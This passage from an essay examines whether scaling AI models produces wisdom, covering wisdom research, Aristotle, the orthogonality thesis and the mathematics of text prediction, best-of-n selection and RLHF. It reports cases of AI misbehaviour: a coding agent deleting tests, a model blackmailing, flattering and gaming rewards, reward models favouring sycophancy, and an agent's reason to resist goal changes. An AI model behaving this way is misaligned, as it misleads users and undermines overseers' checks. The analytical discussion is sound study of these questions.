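Wisdom also varies a lot within one person. The Psychologist describes experiments in which people's wisdom about one topic, such as the meaning of life, was only a limited guide to their wisdom about another, such as a family dispute. In diary studies, people reflected on the most difficult issue of each day, and their wise thinking fluctuated widely. *More on the MORE Life Experience Model* reports that people who talked about a past conflict and another difficult event in their lives did not reflect equally wisely on both.

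Some researchers draw a strong conclusion from such findings, as in the title of Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes (2020), *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon*. In *Wisdom in time*, Grossmann, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue for dynamic models of wisdom. The variation is a good reason not to sort people into the wise and the unwise based on one test, but it does not show that the situation is part of the wisdom. A swimmer's times depend on the pool, the competition and how she slept, but we still attribute the speed to her.

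Work on institutions comes closer to supporting the constitutive claim. In *A wiser society, one person at a time?*, Grossmann (2026) recalls asking leading behavioural scientists on his podcast what structural change would help communities decide more wisely. Most recommended improving individuals, for instance by teaching people to regulate their emotions. Grossmann calls this "trickle-up wisdom" and thinks it risks the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is good for each member is good for the group.

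His own laboratory is one of his examples. As a new professor he concentrated on each trainee's individual performance, hoping to help them survive in a competitive profession. They began competing with one another and hiding their difficulties. The laboratory studied intellectual humility, yet its members found it hard to admit mistakes or point out his. The problem took years to fix. He started giving credit for help and criticism as well as for individual output, and added informal meetings where people could try out half-formed ideas. He makes a similar point about organ donation in Spain, where a 1979 opt-out law did little by itself. Donation rates began to climb a decade later, after the country put trained coordinators in every hospital.

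These cases make it plausible that a group's wisdom is more than the sum of its members' wisdom. A laboratory can be full of humble people and still have nobody who admits an error, and the same might be true of a group of AI agents. But a laboratory is partly made of relations between people, so we should expect its wisdom to depend on those relations. It doesn't follow that any one member's wisdom depends on them too, just as a football player's fitness doesn't consist in relations between players even though the team's coordination does.

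### Wisdom between people

The sociologist Ricca Edmondson gives a fuller account of wisdom as social. In *Studying or Seeking Wisdom* (2017), she favours traditions that see wisdom as tentative, "developing between people", and dependent on circumstances that help or hinder it. She observes that many people we call wise help others see a problem differently more than they give advice. Proverbs work in a similar way. In her view, the contradictions between ancient proverbs don't matter, because they were meant to make the listener judge which one fits.

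Suppose a man asks his aunt whether to sell the family farm, and she only asks what he would tell his daughter to do. He realises he has been keeping the farm to please his dead father, and he sells it. A psychologist might credit the aunt with skill and the nephew with self-knowledge. A researcher using Edmondson's approach would study how they arrived together at an answer neither had at the start.

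This describes much good counsel better than a sage handing down answers does. But a chatbot could also have asked the aunt's question. If wisdom happens in exchanges, neither a person nor a machine can be wise alone, but a machine might still take part in a wise exchange. Ruling out machines would require arguing that the exchange needs two people, perhaps because it mattered that the question came from an aunt who had known his father.

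Edmondson does not claim that all wisdom is like this. She warns against assuming that every society has meant the same thing by wisdom, and mentions traditions in which it is a gift from God or belongs to authoritative sages. She also presents the sociological approach as a complement to psychology.

How people use the word "wise" is some evidence about the concept. In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (2024), Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues asked people in 16 samples to compare ten individuals, including a scientist, a teacher, a doctor, a 12-year-old and themselves. Participants judged which of two individuals would be more likely to, for example, think logically or care for others' feelings when facing a difficult choice. The 19 characteristics they considered fell into two groups in every region. The first, reflective orientation, covers thinking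 before acting, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. The second, socio-emotional awareness, covers care for others' feelings, attention to their perspectives and humility.

Participants also rated how wise each individual was. The ratings correlated at .47 with reflective orientation and at .23 with socio-emotional awareness. When Rudnev and colleagues used both to predict the ratings, the result had the same form as the equation for knowledge and concern in the previous section. Leaving out the constant, it was roughly:

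$$W = 0.51R - 0.15S + 0.09RS$$

W is the wisdom rating, R is reflective orientation and S is socio-emotional awareness. An extra unit of S changes the rating by −0.15 + 0.09R, which is negative unless R is above about 1.7 on the model's scale. So among people who seemed equally and moderately reflective, those who seemed more socially aware got lower wisdom ratings. Participants saw the scientist and the teacher as about equally reflective and the teacher as more socially aware, but they rated the scientist wiser. They gave the highest ratings to people who seemed both highly reflective and highly socially aware.

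This doesn't fit well with the idea that people everywhere think of wisdom as mainly a matter of relationships. Rudnev and colleagues mention hermits, whom many cultures revere for their insight despite their detachment from society. But the study has limits as a test of the constitutive claim. All 19 characteristics describe individuals, so participants could not say that the wisdom lay in a conversation. The samples were not representative of their countries, and all ten individuals were human. The equation also predicts whom people call wise, and people may be wrong about that.

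### From influence to constitution

None of the experiments establishes the constitutive claim, that relations are part of wisdom, and better experiments of the same kind would not establish it either. The experiments vary people's company, culture or point of view and then measure how well those people reason. An effect of any size shows only that other people influence wisdom. Establishing the constitutive claim also requires an argument about what wisdom is.

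Staudinger and Joos offer several reasons for thinking that wisdom is social. They say that wisdom could not develop outside a community because it comes from comparing many lives, which is a claim about how wisdom is learned. They also say that an isolated individual could not be wise because nobody could recognise the person as wise, but someone can be wise without being recognised as wise. Finally, they suggest that wisdom may be too large a body of knowledge for a single mind to hold. That reason depends on the limits of human minds, and a language model has taken in accounts of far more lives than anyone could read about. If size were the difficulty, scaling would be a sensible way to deal with it.

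A thought experiment helps to separate the claim that other people influence a person's wisdom from the claim that her relations with them are part of what it consists in. A 2020 episode of the podcast On Wisdom, *The Meaning of Wisdom Before and During the Pandemic (with Ricca Edmondson)*, asked what social distancing would imply if wisdom requires a social context. In a more extreme case, a ship leaves a wise woman alone on a desert island. She immediately stops being anyone's neighbour or colleague, but most people would probably say that she does not immediately become less wise. Her judgement might well be worse after ten years without anyone to contradict her, but that would be an effect of isolation. The case also fits the view in the philosophical paper *Wisdom* that wisdom consists in knowledge of how to live well, since she keeps her knowledge on the island.

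A better argument for the constitutive claim starts from what wise people do. Willa, the mother from the previous section, had children who were arguing about money. If she had worked out by herself exactly the division they would eventually have agreed on, and imposed it, the money would have been divided the same way, but the children would not have made peace. A compromise is good partly because the people concerned reached it. The same goes for an apology or a reconciliation, which nobody can carry out alone.

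This argument succeeds for some problems. A machine could not deal wisely with a family quarrel by deciding it without involving the family, however good its decision. But the argument doesn't show that the judgement to bring the children together is itself a relation with them. Willa could reach that judgement on her own, and perhaps a machine could too. Glück and Weststrate say that wise people typically listen to everyone involved, often ask for advice, and don't usually tell others what to do. An agent that never consulted anyone would therefore fail by most standards, and autonomous wisdom, if it is possible, has to include knowing when to stop and ask others.

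### Language is social too

Defenders of scaling can accept that wisdom is social and point out that language is too. Words get their meanings from how communities use them, and children learn them from the people who talk to them. Language models nevertheless learned to write fluent English from text, without a childhood or a community. If a system can recover one social practice from its written record, then the fact that wisdom is social is no reason to think it can't recover wisdom too. The scheme Staudinger and Joos use classifies contact with written material as an indirect form of social interaction, so by that standard pretraining involves a vast amount of it.

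This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that "social" settles the matter. Its weakness is that the written record is a much better guide to language than to wisdom. A reader can usually tell from a text whether its sentences are grammatical, but has much less to go on in judging whether its advice was good. An advice column prints a letter about a marriage and an answer, but rarely reports how the marriage was going five years later. An aunt who gives her nephew bad advice about a farm will hear about it for years. He can blame her, she can apologise, and she will probably be more careful next time. Pretraining corrects a model when it mispredicts the columnist's next word, whether or not the columnist's advice was good.

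Novels, biographies and court files do describe the consequences of decisions, and letters to advice columnists often describe the results of earlier bad advice. Post-training adds human correction, although raters usually judge an answer without experiencing the consequences of following it. More text and more ratings might make up for some of what is missing.

Wisdom researchers take correction seriously. In an October 2026 podcast episode, Cassidy and Grossmann asked whether wisdom can exist in organisations and technologies as well as in individuals. Their guest Justin Brienza discussed ways to build wisdom into institutions, such as appointing people to argue against a plan, imagining in advance that the plan has failed, and rewarding dissent. A developer could set up similar arrangements around an AI agent, but the agent would then no longer be acting alone.

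If people need accountability in order to learn, then models are missing a part of training, and developers could try to supply it by letting a model find out how its advice turned out. If being answerable to others is part of being wise, more text cannot help, because reading about accountability does not make a model accountable to anyone. This second view is probably the most plausible form of the constitutive claim, but an anonymous letter can contain wise advice even though its writer will never have to answer for it. Accountability therefore looks more like a safeguard for good judgement than a part of it.

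In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that large models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, give people a way to use information that others have accumulated. They argue that it is a mistake to think of the models mainly as intelligent agents. On this view, the defenders of scaling are right that a model can pass on much of what people have learned about living together, but calling the model wise would be as odd as calling a library wise because it holds the works of Aristotle. Scaling would make the model a better source of what people have learned, and the people who use it might become wiser.

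The comparison suits a chatbot that summarises what others have said about divorce. It is less suited to an agent that decides which files to delete, since libraries don't act on what is in their books. A system can originate as a cultural technology and still make decisions, and people can reasonably ask whether those decisions are wise.

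## Philosophical arguments that intelligence does not add up to wisdom

Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years that wisdom is more than intelligence applied to the problems of life. If they are right, developers could keep making models more intelligent without making them wiser. The oldest arguments come from Aristotle's account of practical wisdom (phronesis), the ability to judge well what to do in particular circumstances for the sake of a good life.

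### Experience of particulars

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that young people can become excellent mathematicians, but that nobody expects to find a young person with practical wisdom. His explanation amounts to this argument:

1. Practical wisdom requires familiarity with particular things and situations, as well as general truths.
2. People gain that familiarity only through long experience.
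3. A person can excel at mathematics without it, because mathematics deals with abstractions.
4. So excellence at mathematics does not bring practical wisdom.

In one of Aristotle's examples, a man who knows only that chicken is good for people is more likely to make someone healthy than a man who knows that light meats are easy to digest but not which meats are light. Aristotle adds that a person deliberating may be wrong about either a general truth, such as that heavy water is bad, or a particular fact, such as that this water is heavy.

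An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis looks much like Aristotle's young mathematician, who has skill but lacks the experience that wisdom requires. The best reply is that the AI's youth does not matter, because a language model has absorbed the recorded experience of far more people than anyone could meet. Aristotle thought people could benefit from the experience of others. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he advises listening to older people even when they cannot prove what they say, because "experience has given them an eye". A model's training data contains many of their sayings, often along with the events that prompted them.

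This reply is good for general truths and typical cases, but weaker for noticing the facts of a particular situation. Text can teach a model that heavy water is bad, but somebody still has to notice that this water is heavy. A woman who writes to a chatbot about her marriage has already chosen which facts to mention, while a friend sitting in her kitchen might notice the empty bottles. The chatbot can ask questions, but it has to guess which ones to ask. A coding agent has an advantage here because it can inspect the files directly.

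Reinforcement learning also gives models something like experience of their own, at least in tasks with quick and clear results. So Aristotle's argument is mainly a reason to doubt that pretraining is enough for wisdom, and it doesn't rule out a wise machine.

Aristotle also remarks that the young have no conviction about matters that depend on experience "but merely use the proper language". A critic could say the same of language models. Conviction is difficult to test, but someone who has it does not usually drop a judgement because the listener looks displeased. We would therefore expect sycophancy from an adviser with the language and no conviction. But a coward with excellent judgement would also be sycophantic, so sycophancy alone does not show that an adviser lacks conviction.

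### Cleverness and goodness

Aristotle's other argument is about aims. He defines cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but otherwise it is "mere smartness". He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good:

1. Practical wisdom means reasoning well towards ends that really are good.
2. Only a good person reliably sees which ends are good, because vice distorts a person's view of them.
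3. A clever person need not be good.
4. So cleverness is not enough for practical wisdom.

He does think that practical wisdom requires cleverness, much as most psychologists think that wisdom requires some intelligence.

Aristotle also contrasts practical wisdom with skill. A deliberate mistake counts less against a person's skill than an accidental one, but it counts more against their practical wisdom. A chess teacher who deliberately loses to a child is still good at chess, but a father who deliberately ruins his son is not wise, even if he knew how to raise him well. If this is right, test scores can't establish that a system is wise, because they measure what it can do, not what it is inclined to do.

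The weakest premise is that only good people can see which ends are good. A con man may see what would be good for the widow he is robbing, and may need to in order to win her trust. If so, a model could learn from text which ends are good, and give wise answers, whatever its own aims were. Aristotle could reply that the con man is still not wise, because what is good for the widow gives him no reason to act. This reply hardly matters when judging a single answer, but it matters a great deal for autonomous wisdom, because people would not trust such an agent to act for them unsupervised.

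Rewarding a model for good acts may not make it good. Aristotle argues that people who do just acts unwillingly, or for some ulterior reason, are not yet just, because a good person chooses such acts for their own sake. Post-training rewards a model's acts, and as long as the right act also earns the reward, the model's behaviour won't show whether it has learned to pursue the right act or the reward. Parents face a similar problem when they praise a child for sharing, yet plenty of children grow up to be generous, so the difficulty doesn't show that training must fail.

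### Accepting a goal and questioning it

Chang uses the case of a patient with persistent back pain to explain what went wrong with the coding agent that cleaned up a repository by deleting its tests. The patient takes a painkiller and returns to normal life, but the pain was a sign of an injury, which gets worse unnoticed until it cannot be repaired. Deleting the tests was similarly effective, but it removed a way to detect the project's faults and left the faults in place.

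Chang's argument from such cases runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence finds the best way to achieve a given goal.
2. Wisdom asks whether anyone should pursue that goal, and within what limits.
3. Getting better at achieving a fixed goal does not lead a system to question it.
4. So more intelligence does not by itself produce wisdom.

The opposing view, the intelligence-completeness thesis, is that enough intelligence brings wisdom. A defender can say that both of Chang's examples show too little intelligence. A more intelligent patient would have seen a doctor, since the patient presumably wanted to be healthy and not just free of pain. A more intelligent agent would have understood that whoever asked for a tidy repository wanted one that worked.

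This answers both examples well, but only because the damage in them falls on the goal itself, properly understood. It fails when the damage falls on someone the goal leaves out. Suppose a factory earns 100 if it dumps its waste in a river and 90 if it treats the waste first. Villagers downstream would win 100 in court if they could trace the waste to the factory. If the chance of that is 20%, dumping earns 80 on average, and a manager who cares only about profit will treat the waste. If the chance is 2%, dumping earns 98 on average, and he will dump it. A more intelligent manager would estimate the chance more accurately, and might find a way to reduce it, but he would still give the villagers' health no weight for its own sake.

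The thesis is most plausible for long-term planning, because almost any lasting goal gives an agent a reason to look ahead. It is fairly plausible for avoiding irreversible losses, since an agent that keeps its options open can correct its mistakes. It is much less plausible for considering other people, because a merely intelligent agent has to consider them only when they can help or hinder it.

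Intelligence might even make an agent less willing to question its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out that an agent will usually achieve less of what it wants now if it later comes to want something else, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that wants to become more compassionate. He also suggests that people may let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. A language model trained on the writings of people who disagree with one another may be more like a person in this respect than like an agent with one precise goal. If so, it has other values it can use to question any goal it is given.

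Chang's remedy is a governing layer above the part of the system that pursues goals. Before the system acts, the layer makes explicit how far ahead it is counting consequences, whose interests it is counting and which losses nobody could undo. It can then revise the goal, choose a temporary action that is easy to reverse, refuse, or refer the matter to people. People also control changes to the layer's rules. Chang writes the revision of a goal as

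$$U' = T_{\text{wisdom}}(U; H, R, I)$$

where U is the original goal, U′ the revised one, H the time horizon, R the range of people who count and I the irreversible losses. Chang leaves the details of T, and all experimental tests, to later work. There is no evidence yet that the layer would work, and Chang does not claim that it would make a system wise in the way a person is.

The formula also makes the line between intelligence and wisdom look less sharp. U′ is another goal for the rest of the system to pursue. A developer who knew how to calculate it could try to train the system to pursue it from the start, without a separate layer. The layer also needs intelligence, because it must work out that villagers downstream are affected before it can protect them. Chang concedes that the boundary is blurred, and that a model trained on human deliberation may pick up patterns of reasoning that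 look wise. But those patterns may not hold up in unfamiliar situations or when someone tries to break them.

Chang cites Odysseus to show that wisdom can exist without continuous intelligence. Odysseus had himself tied up in advance so that he could not give in to the Sirens' song, and the ropes kept him safe after he stopped thinking clearly. But he was thinking clearly when he arranged for them, so it seems more natural to credit the wisdom to him than to the ropes. Chang's remaining evidence is that failures such as sycophancy persist as models improve, which is an empirical claim that has to be tested by measurement.

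### What orthogonality rules out

Chang also relies on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in the same paper. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

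Intelligence does not entail wisdom, because an agent could be highly intelligent and still unwise. The sand-counter could be as intelligent as we like, but it is not wise, since it would let the islanders drown to avoid losing count. One possible agent of this kind is enough for the argument, even if nobody ever builds it.

A post called *the domain of orthogonality* objects that many combinations of goals and intelligence would be impossible if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them. A sufficiently intelligent sand-counter would then discover that it ought to save the islanders, and would want to. Bostrom answers that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty a full understanding of morality requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday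 over a mild ache on any other day. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan with great skill.

Bostrom's answer works because he defines intelligence narrowly. Sternberg, who counts some attitudes as part of intelligence, could reject that definition and perhaps the thesis too. But anyone who uses a broader definition needs new evidence that larger models are more intelligent in that sense, because tests of mathematics and coding mostly measure the narrow kind.

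Orthogonality therefore refutes the claim that intelligence entails wisdom, but it does not support Chang's further conclusion that wisdom "must be installed", because the thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. A brilliant surgeon who cannot read is possible, but there are hardly any, because people learn surgery partly from books. Similarly, the training that makes a model intelligent might usually make it wise as well. Bostrom says in a footnote that his claim is about logical possibility, not about how easy it would be to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal. He also thought that an artificial mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. A language model is not a copy of a brain, but it does learn from what people wrote.

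With language models, it may be easier to build an AI with human-like values than one with a simple goal, like counting sand, though Bostrom expected the opposite. A developer who wanted a highly capable sand-counter would probably start with a model already trained on a great deal of writing about right and wrong, and would then have to train it to pursue only counting sand.

### Learning values from human text

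Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because people mostly write things their readers will find morally acceptable, so a model that learns to predict text picks up values along with facts. If someone asks it to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly add something like "morally wrong". If someone asks it to design a factory that makes as many paperclips as possible, it won't propose using human flesh as raw material.

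Heylighen also argues that no intelligence could work without values, because it has to ignore nearly everything it might consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could check them all, so an intelligent system needs a sense of what is relevant, and Heylighen regards relevance as a matter of values.

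This second argument uses "values" too broadly. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, and a good chess program has those, since it ranks positions by how promising they are, but none of its preferences concern cruelty. A swindler also has an excellent sense of what is relevant, without caring about the victims. Intelligence may well require preferences of some kind, but they need not include concern for anyone.

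The argument from text is stronger, though it supports a tendency rather than a guarantee. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, describes experiments in which Sofroniew and colleagues found representations of emotion concepts inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Manipulating these representations changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered users or gamed its tasks for reward. The model had surely learned from its training text that blackmail is wrong, but that knowledge did not reliably prevent it from blackmailing people.

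Further training can also change a model's conduct. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley et al., Nature), which *Value Entanglement* (2026) cites, reports such a change. In its best-known experiment, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user went on to give malicious advice about unrelated subjects. The model presumably knew about as much as before, so this looks like orthogonality in practice, with similar intelligence serving different aims. But the narrow training changed its conduct on many subjects at once, which suggests that its values were connected. Both results fit the idea that human text gives a model knowledge of human values and some inclination to follow them, and that later training can strengthen or wreck that inclination.

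### Bodies, stakes and judgement

Other critics are less worried about a model's goals than about its lack of contact with the world. Peschl, Wagenender and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Expect AI to be Wise?*, argue along these lines:

1. Wisdom grows out of direct, bodily engagement with the world, which changes the person as well as the world.
2. Language models deal only with texts, images and other representations that people have already made.
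3. So language models can be wise only to a very limited extent.

Peschl and colleagues draw on "4E" theories in cognitive science, which hold that thinking is embodied, embedded in its surroundings, extended into tools and enacted through what a creature does. They also follow Hanne De Jaegher, who holds that knowing someone well means letting them be, without forcing them into one's own categories. For example, a mother who is certain that her son is shy may not notice that he has changed, while a wiser mother lets him surprise her. Peschl and colleagues call this mutual responsiveness "resonance", a term they take from the sociologist Hartmut Rosa. They think a model can't achieve it because it imposes patterns learned in training.

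Their survey does little to support the first premise. They asked people to describe when they experience resonance, and the 144 who responded in full mentioned such things as nature, empathy, personal growth and belonging. These answers show what the participants understood by resonance, but not that people who experience more of it are wiser.

The second premise describes chatbots better than agents. A coding agent that runs a program that crashes encounters the crash directly, rather than reading someone's account of one. Most such encounters leave no lasting mark on current models. Heylighen notes that if a user seems to upset a chatbot and then deletes the conversation, no trace of the upset remains. But developers could change this by giving a model a lasting memory.

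Giving an AI system something to lose would be harder. Heylighen argues that living things have their own values because they must maintain themselves or die. A robot body would not be enough, since its hard parts need little more than electricity. Zare similarly holds that character requires a body whose regulation gives the system its own stakes, enough continuity for its experiences to form a history, and a sense of self that ties this history to lasting values. Zare cites Constantinescu and Crisp, who argue that robots cannot literally be virtuous because they lack right feeling, choice and practical wisdom. Zare is more cautious and does not claim to prove that no other design could have character. A system could meet all three of Zare's conditions and still have indefensible aims, so having something to lose would not solve Aristotle's problem of cleverness without goodness.

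In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgement, which requires a commitment to the world itself and not just to one's representation of it. For example, a nurse whose chart shows a patient to be stable might look at the patient, doubt the chart and call a doctor. An AI system could learn to check charts against patients, but Smith argues that it would still be reckoning unless the system cared whether it was right. He doubted that deep learning would lead to judgement, but he did not argue that no machine could have it.

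The best reply to the argument from stakes comes from Grossmann and Kross's experiments on Solomon's paradox, in which people reasoned more wisely about a friend being betrayed than about being betrayed themselves, even though they had less to lose. A defender of the argument could answer that people judge a friend's situation well only because they have had something to lose in the past and know what betrayal is like. That is plausible, but it makes stakes part of how people learn wisdom, so the question is again how much a model can learn from other people's experience.

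### Wisdom as what a system does

Functional accounts avoid most of these difficulties by defining wisdom through behaviour. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2023), in *From Knowledge to Wisdom*, define wisdom as the correct application of knowledge, through effective behaviour, to create practical and ethical value. In their formal version, a specification, Φ, prescribes how an agent should behave in every situation that can arise in its domain, given the situations that came before. Φ draws on a body of knowledge about the domain and an ethical theory, and following it must create value at every step. An agent that meets such a specification in every situation is wise in its domain, even if it has no feelings, consciousness or living body.

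On this definition, an automatic door is wise if it opens whenever someone needs it to and never closes on anyone. That sounds absurd, though Aristotle mentions that people credit some animals with practical wisdom because they show foresight about their own lives. The more serious problem is that someone else decided what the door should do. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen blame the design when an agent behaves foolishly because its underlying theories are too simple. By the same reasoning, the designer deserves much of the credit when an agent behaves wisely. So the definition shows that artificial wisdom is not contradictory, but it does not capture autonomous wisdom, where the agent supplies the judgement.

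Nobody could write the specification for most of life anyway. *Smart Machines and Wise Guys* (Spence, 2023) contrasts Cheng-hung Tsai's 2020 argument that artificial wisdom is possible in principle and in practice with a view held by virtue ethicists. As Jason Swartwood and Valerie Tiberius set out that view, nobody can codify a wise person's understanding in principles that would let someone without virtue reliably work out what to do. A principle such as "Maximise everyone's happiness in the long run" would be enough if it captured everything that matters in every situation, but virtue ethicists think it doesn't.

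These views could both be true, though Spence presents them as contrary. If nobody can codify wisdom, programmers who try to produce it by writing explicit rules will fail. But a language model learns its rules for giving advice from examples, and even its developers could not state most of those rules. The difficulty of codifying wisdom is therefore a better argument against hand-written rules than against large-scale learning.

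Tsai's *Wisdom* describes the view that wisdom is knowledge of how to live well. This view also helps the functional side, since a machine could more easily have knowledge than a metabolism. A model might have no life of its own to live well, but to advise people it mainly needs to know how they could live well.

Researchers on "artificial phronesis" want a system that can handle ethical problems in general without following one ethical theory. According to *Artificial consciousness* (Chella, 2023), such a system would have to learn from experience, understand who is involved and what is at stake, improvise in new situations and revise its behaviour afterwards. The experiments so far are modest. In one project, a person and a robot set a dining table in a nursing home where some residents have dementia, while the robot speaks its reasoning aloud. Preliminary results suggest that hearing this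 reasoning makes the person more aware of issues related to people with dementia. That could be useful, but it doesn't show that the robot is wise.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen think language models already have some wisdom, which they call "illusory". They consider the models indirectly embodied because the training texts were written by people with bodies. They suggest asking a model for explanations and alternative arguments to check whether its advice is well founded. That may expose a weak argument, but a model can also give a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

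Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also cite a mathematical limit on checking for wisdom. If a sufficiently general programming system allows both wise and unwise agents, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every agent, whether it is wise, much as no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Someone might still prove that a particular agent is wise, but tests can't establish this when the possible situations are unlimited, because a wise agent must behave correctly in all of them. They conclude that wisdom has to be guaranteed by design. Scaling gives no such guarantee, so on their definition it could produce a wise agent that no one could confirm was wise by testing.

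### Present methods or any machine

Some of these arguments are about how developers build AI now, and others would apply to any machine.

| Argument | What it applies to | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Practical wisdom needs experience of particulars | Present methods, chiefly pretraining | A system that observes situations for itself and learns from the results |
| Models have no direct, lasting contact with the world | Present methods | Agents with lasting memory that learn from what they do |
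| Pursuing a goal gives no reason to question it | Any machine with a single fixed goal | Several values, including concern for others, that can conflict with the goal |
| Cleverness serves bad ends as well as good ones | Any machine, and any person | Evidence that training produces good aims that last |
| Intelligence and final goals can vary independently | Any machine, but only as a matter of possibility | Nothing, since it leaves open what training tends to produce |
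| Wisdom needs a living body, or something like one | Any machine without one | A machine that has to maintain itself, or a case for wisdom without stakes |

Ackoff, a systems theorist whom Wiedermann and van Leeuwen quote, went further than any of these when he denied in 1988 that people could ever build wisdom-generating machines. He thought ethics depends on how the people concerned reach a decision rather than on following rules, which is close to the claim that wisdom consists partly in social relations.

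More computation could help address the first two arguments in the table if developers used it to let models act and learn from the results. It alone would not answer the argument about cleverness, because a system can have bad aims at any level of intelligence. Whether larger models are wiser therefore depends on which aims they acquire as they are scaled up, and the arguments about intelligence cannot establish which aims those will be.

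## What unlimited scaling of text prediction would produce

If developers scaled pretraining until the loss reached its floor, the term E in the scaling formula, they would have a perfect predictor of text. Fairly simple mathematics shows how it would answer a request for advice.

### The perfect predictor

Take one context, such as a letter to an advice columnist, and let p(y) be the probability that answer y follows it in the text the model learns from. The model gives that answer probability q(y). Its expected loss is

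$$L(q) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

where

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

H depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. D is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1. This means −D is at most the sum of q(y) − p(y), which is at most zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. D equals zero only if q and p are the same, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts the true distribution exactly. Language models predict one token at a time, but the loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the result also holds for whole answers.

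Pretraining corrects a model that predicts wise answers more often than they appear in its data. In an invented example, 5% of the answers to letters about a certain dilemma are wise. A perfect predictor gives wise answers a probability of 5%, and its loss in predicting whether an answer is wise is 0.20. A model that gave them a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. A model that gave them a probability of 100% would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to the unwise answers that make up the other 95%.

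If the perfect predictor answers by sampling from its own predictions, it is wise 5% of the time. A small model might be wise 3% or 8% of the time, and scaling would bring either rate closer to 5%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *Transcendence*. If every source is equally likely to answer any given question, a perfect imitator's expected score is the average of the sources' scores, which can't exceed the best source's score.

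Minimising expected loss determines the model's predictions only for contexts that can occur in the text. If a context has probability zero, the model's prediction for it doesn't affect the expected loss. Johnson and colleagues think people need wisdom partly for situations far outside anyone's experience, and there the model's behaviour depends on how it happens to generalise.

### Cues and selection

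People can do better than sample blindly. They can give the model a cue, such as a note that the answer appeared in an anthology of good advice. Suppose the cue precedes 40% of wise answers and 2% of the others. Then the probability of a wise answer after the cue is

$$P(\text{wise}\mid\text{cue}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.51$$

This is a big improvement, and scale helps, because a small model might not learn what the cue implies. But a perfect predictor makes full use of the cue and still gives an unwise answer almost half the time. The remaining errors occur because the anthology's editors included some bad advice.

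A second cue that was equally informative and independent of the first would raise the figure to about 95%. But real cues are rarely independent. For instance, a calm tone and careful wording tend to occur together, and foolish people can have both.

Another method is to draw several answers and let a judge pick the best. With a perfect judge and 16 samples, the method fails only if all 16 are unwise:

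$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

Ninety samples would raise this to 99%. Sixteen samples drawn after the cue would contain a wise answer almost every time. So a perfect predictor combined with a perfect judge could make a very good adviser, provided wise answers are not too rare. If only one answer in a million is wise, it would take nearly 700,000 samples to have an even chance of finding one.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives two limits on what this kind of selection can do. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and only 12.8 for a million. The judge also scores the selected answer above a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for 16 samples, though a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better answer.

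Selecting among several answers does harm if the judge prefers flattery. Suppose 30% of answers flatter the letter-writer, 5% are wise, and none are both. The judge picks a flattering answer if there is one, and otherwise a wise one. A set of 16 samples includes a flattering answer 99.7% of the time, so the judge picks a wise answer only about 0.2% of the time, compared with 5% for a single random sample. Drawing more samples lowers that chance further.

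*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested whether the automatic judges used in post-training have this weakness. The researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the responses with publicly available reward models, which are networks that predict which answers people will prefer. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the corrections. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several responses, agreement with the user became more common on those questions and rarer on the others as the number of samples grew.

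So the judges were right more often than not, and selection strengthened their good preferences as well as their bad ones. But these questions had known answers. Without them, as in a family quarrel, a developer would find it much harder to notice that the judge was rewarding the wrong thing.

### What reinforcement learning does to the predictor

Reinforcement learning builds the judge's preferences into the model. In a common version, developers look for a new model, or policy, π, that earns a high reward r without straying too far from the pretrained model, π₀. They maximise

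$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where β determines how much straying costs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy is

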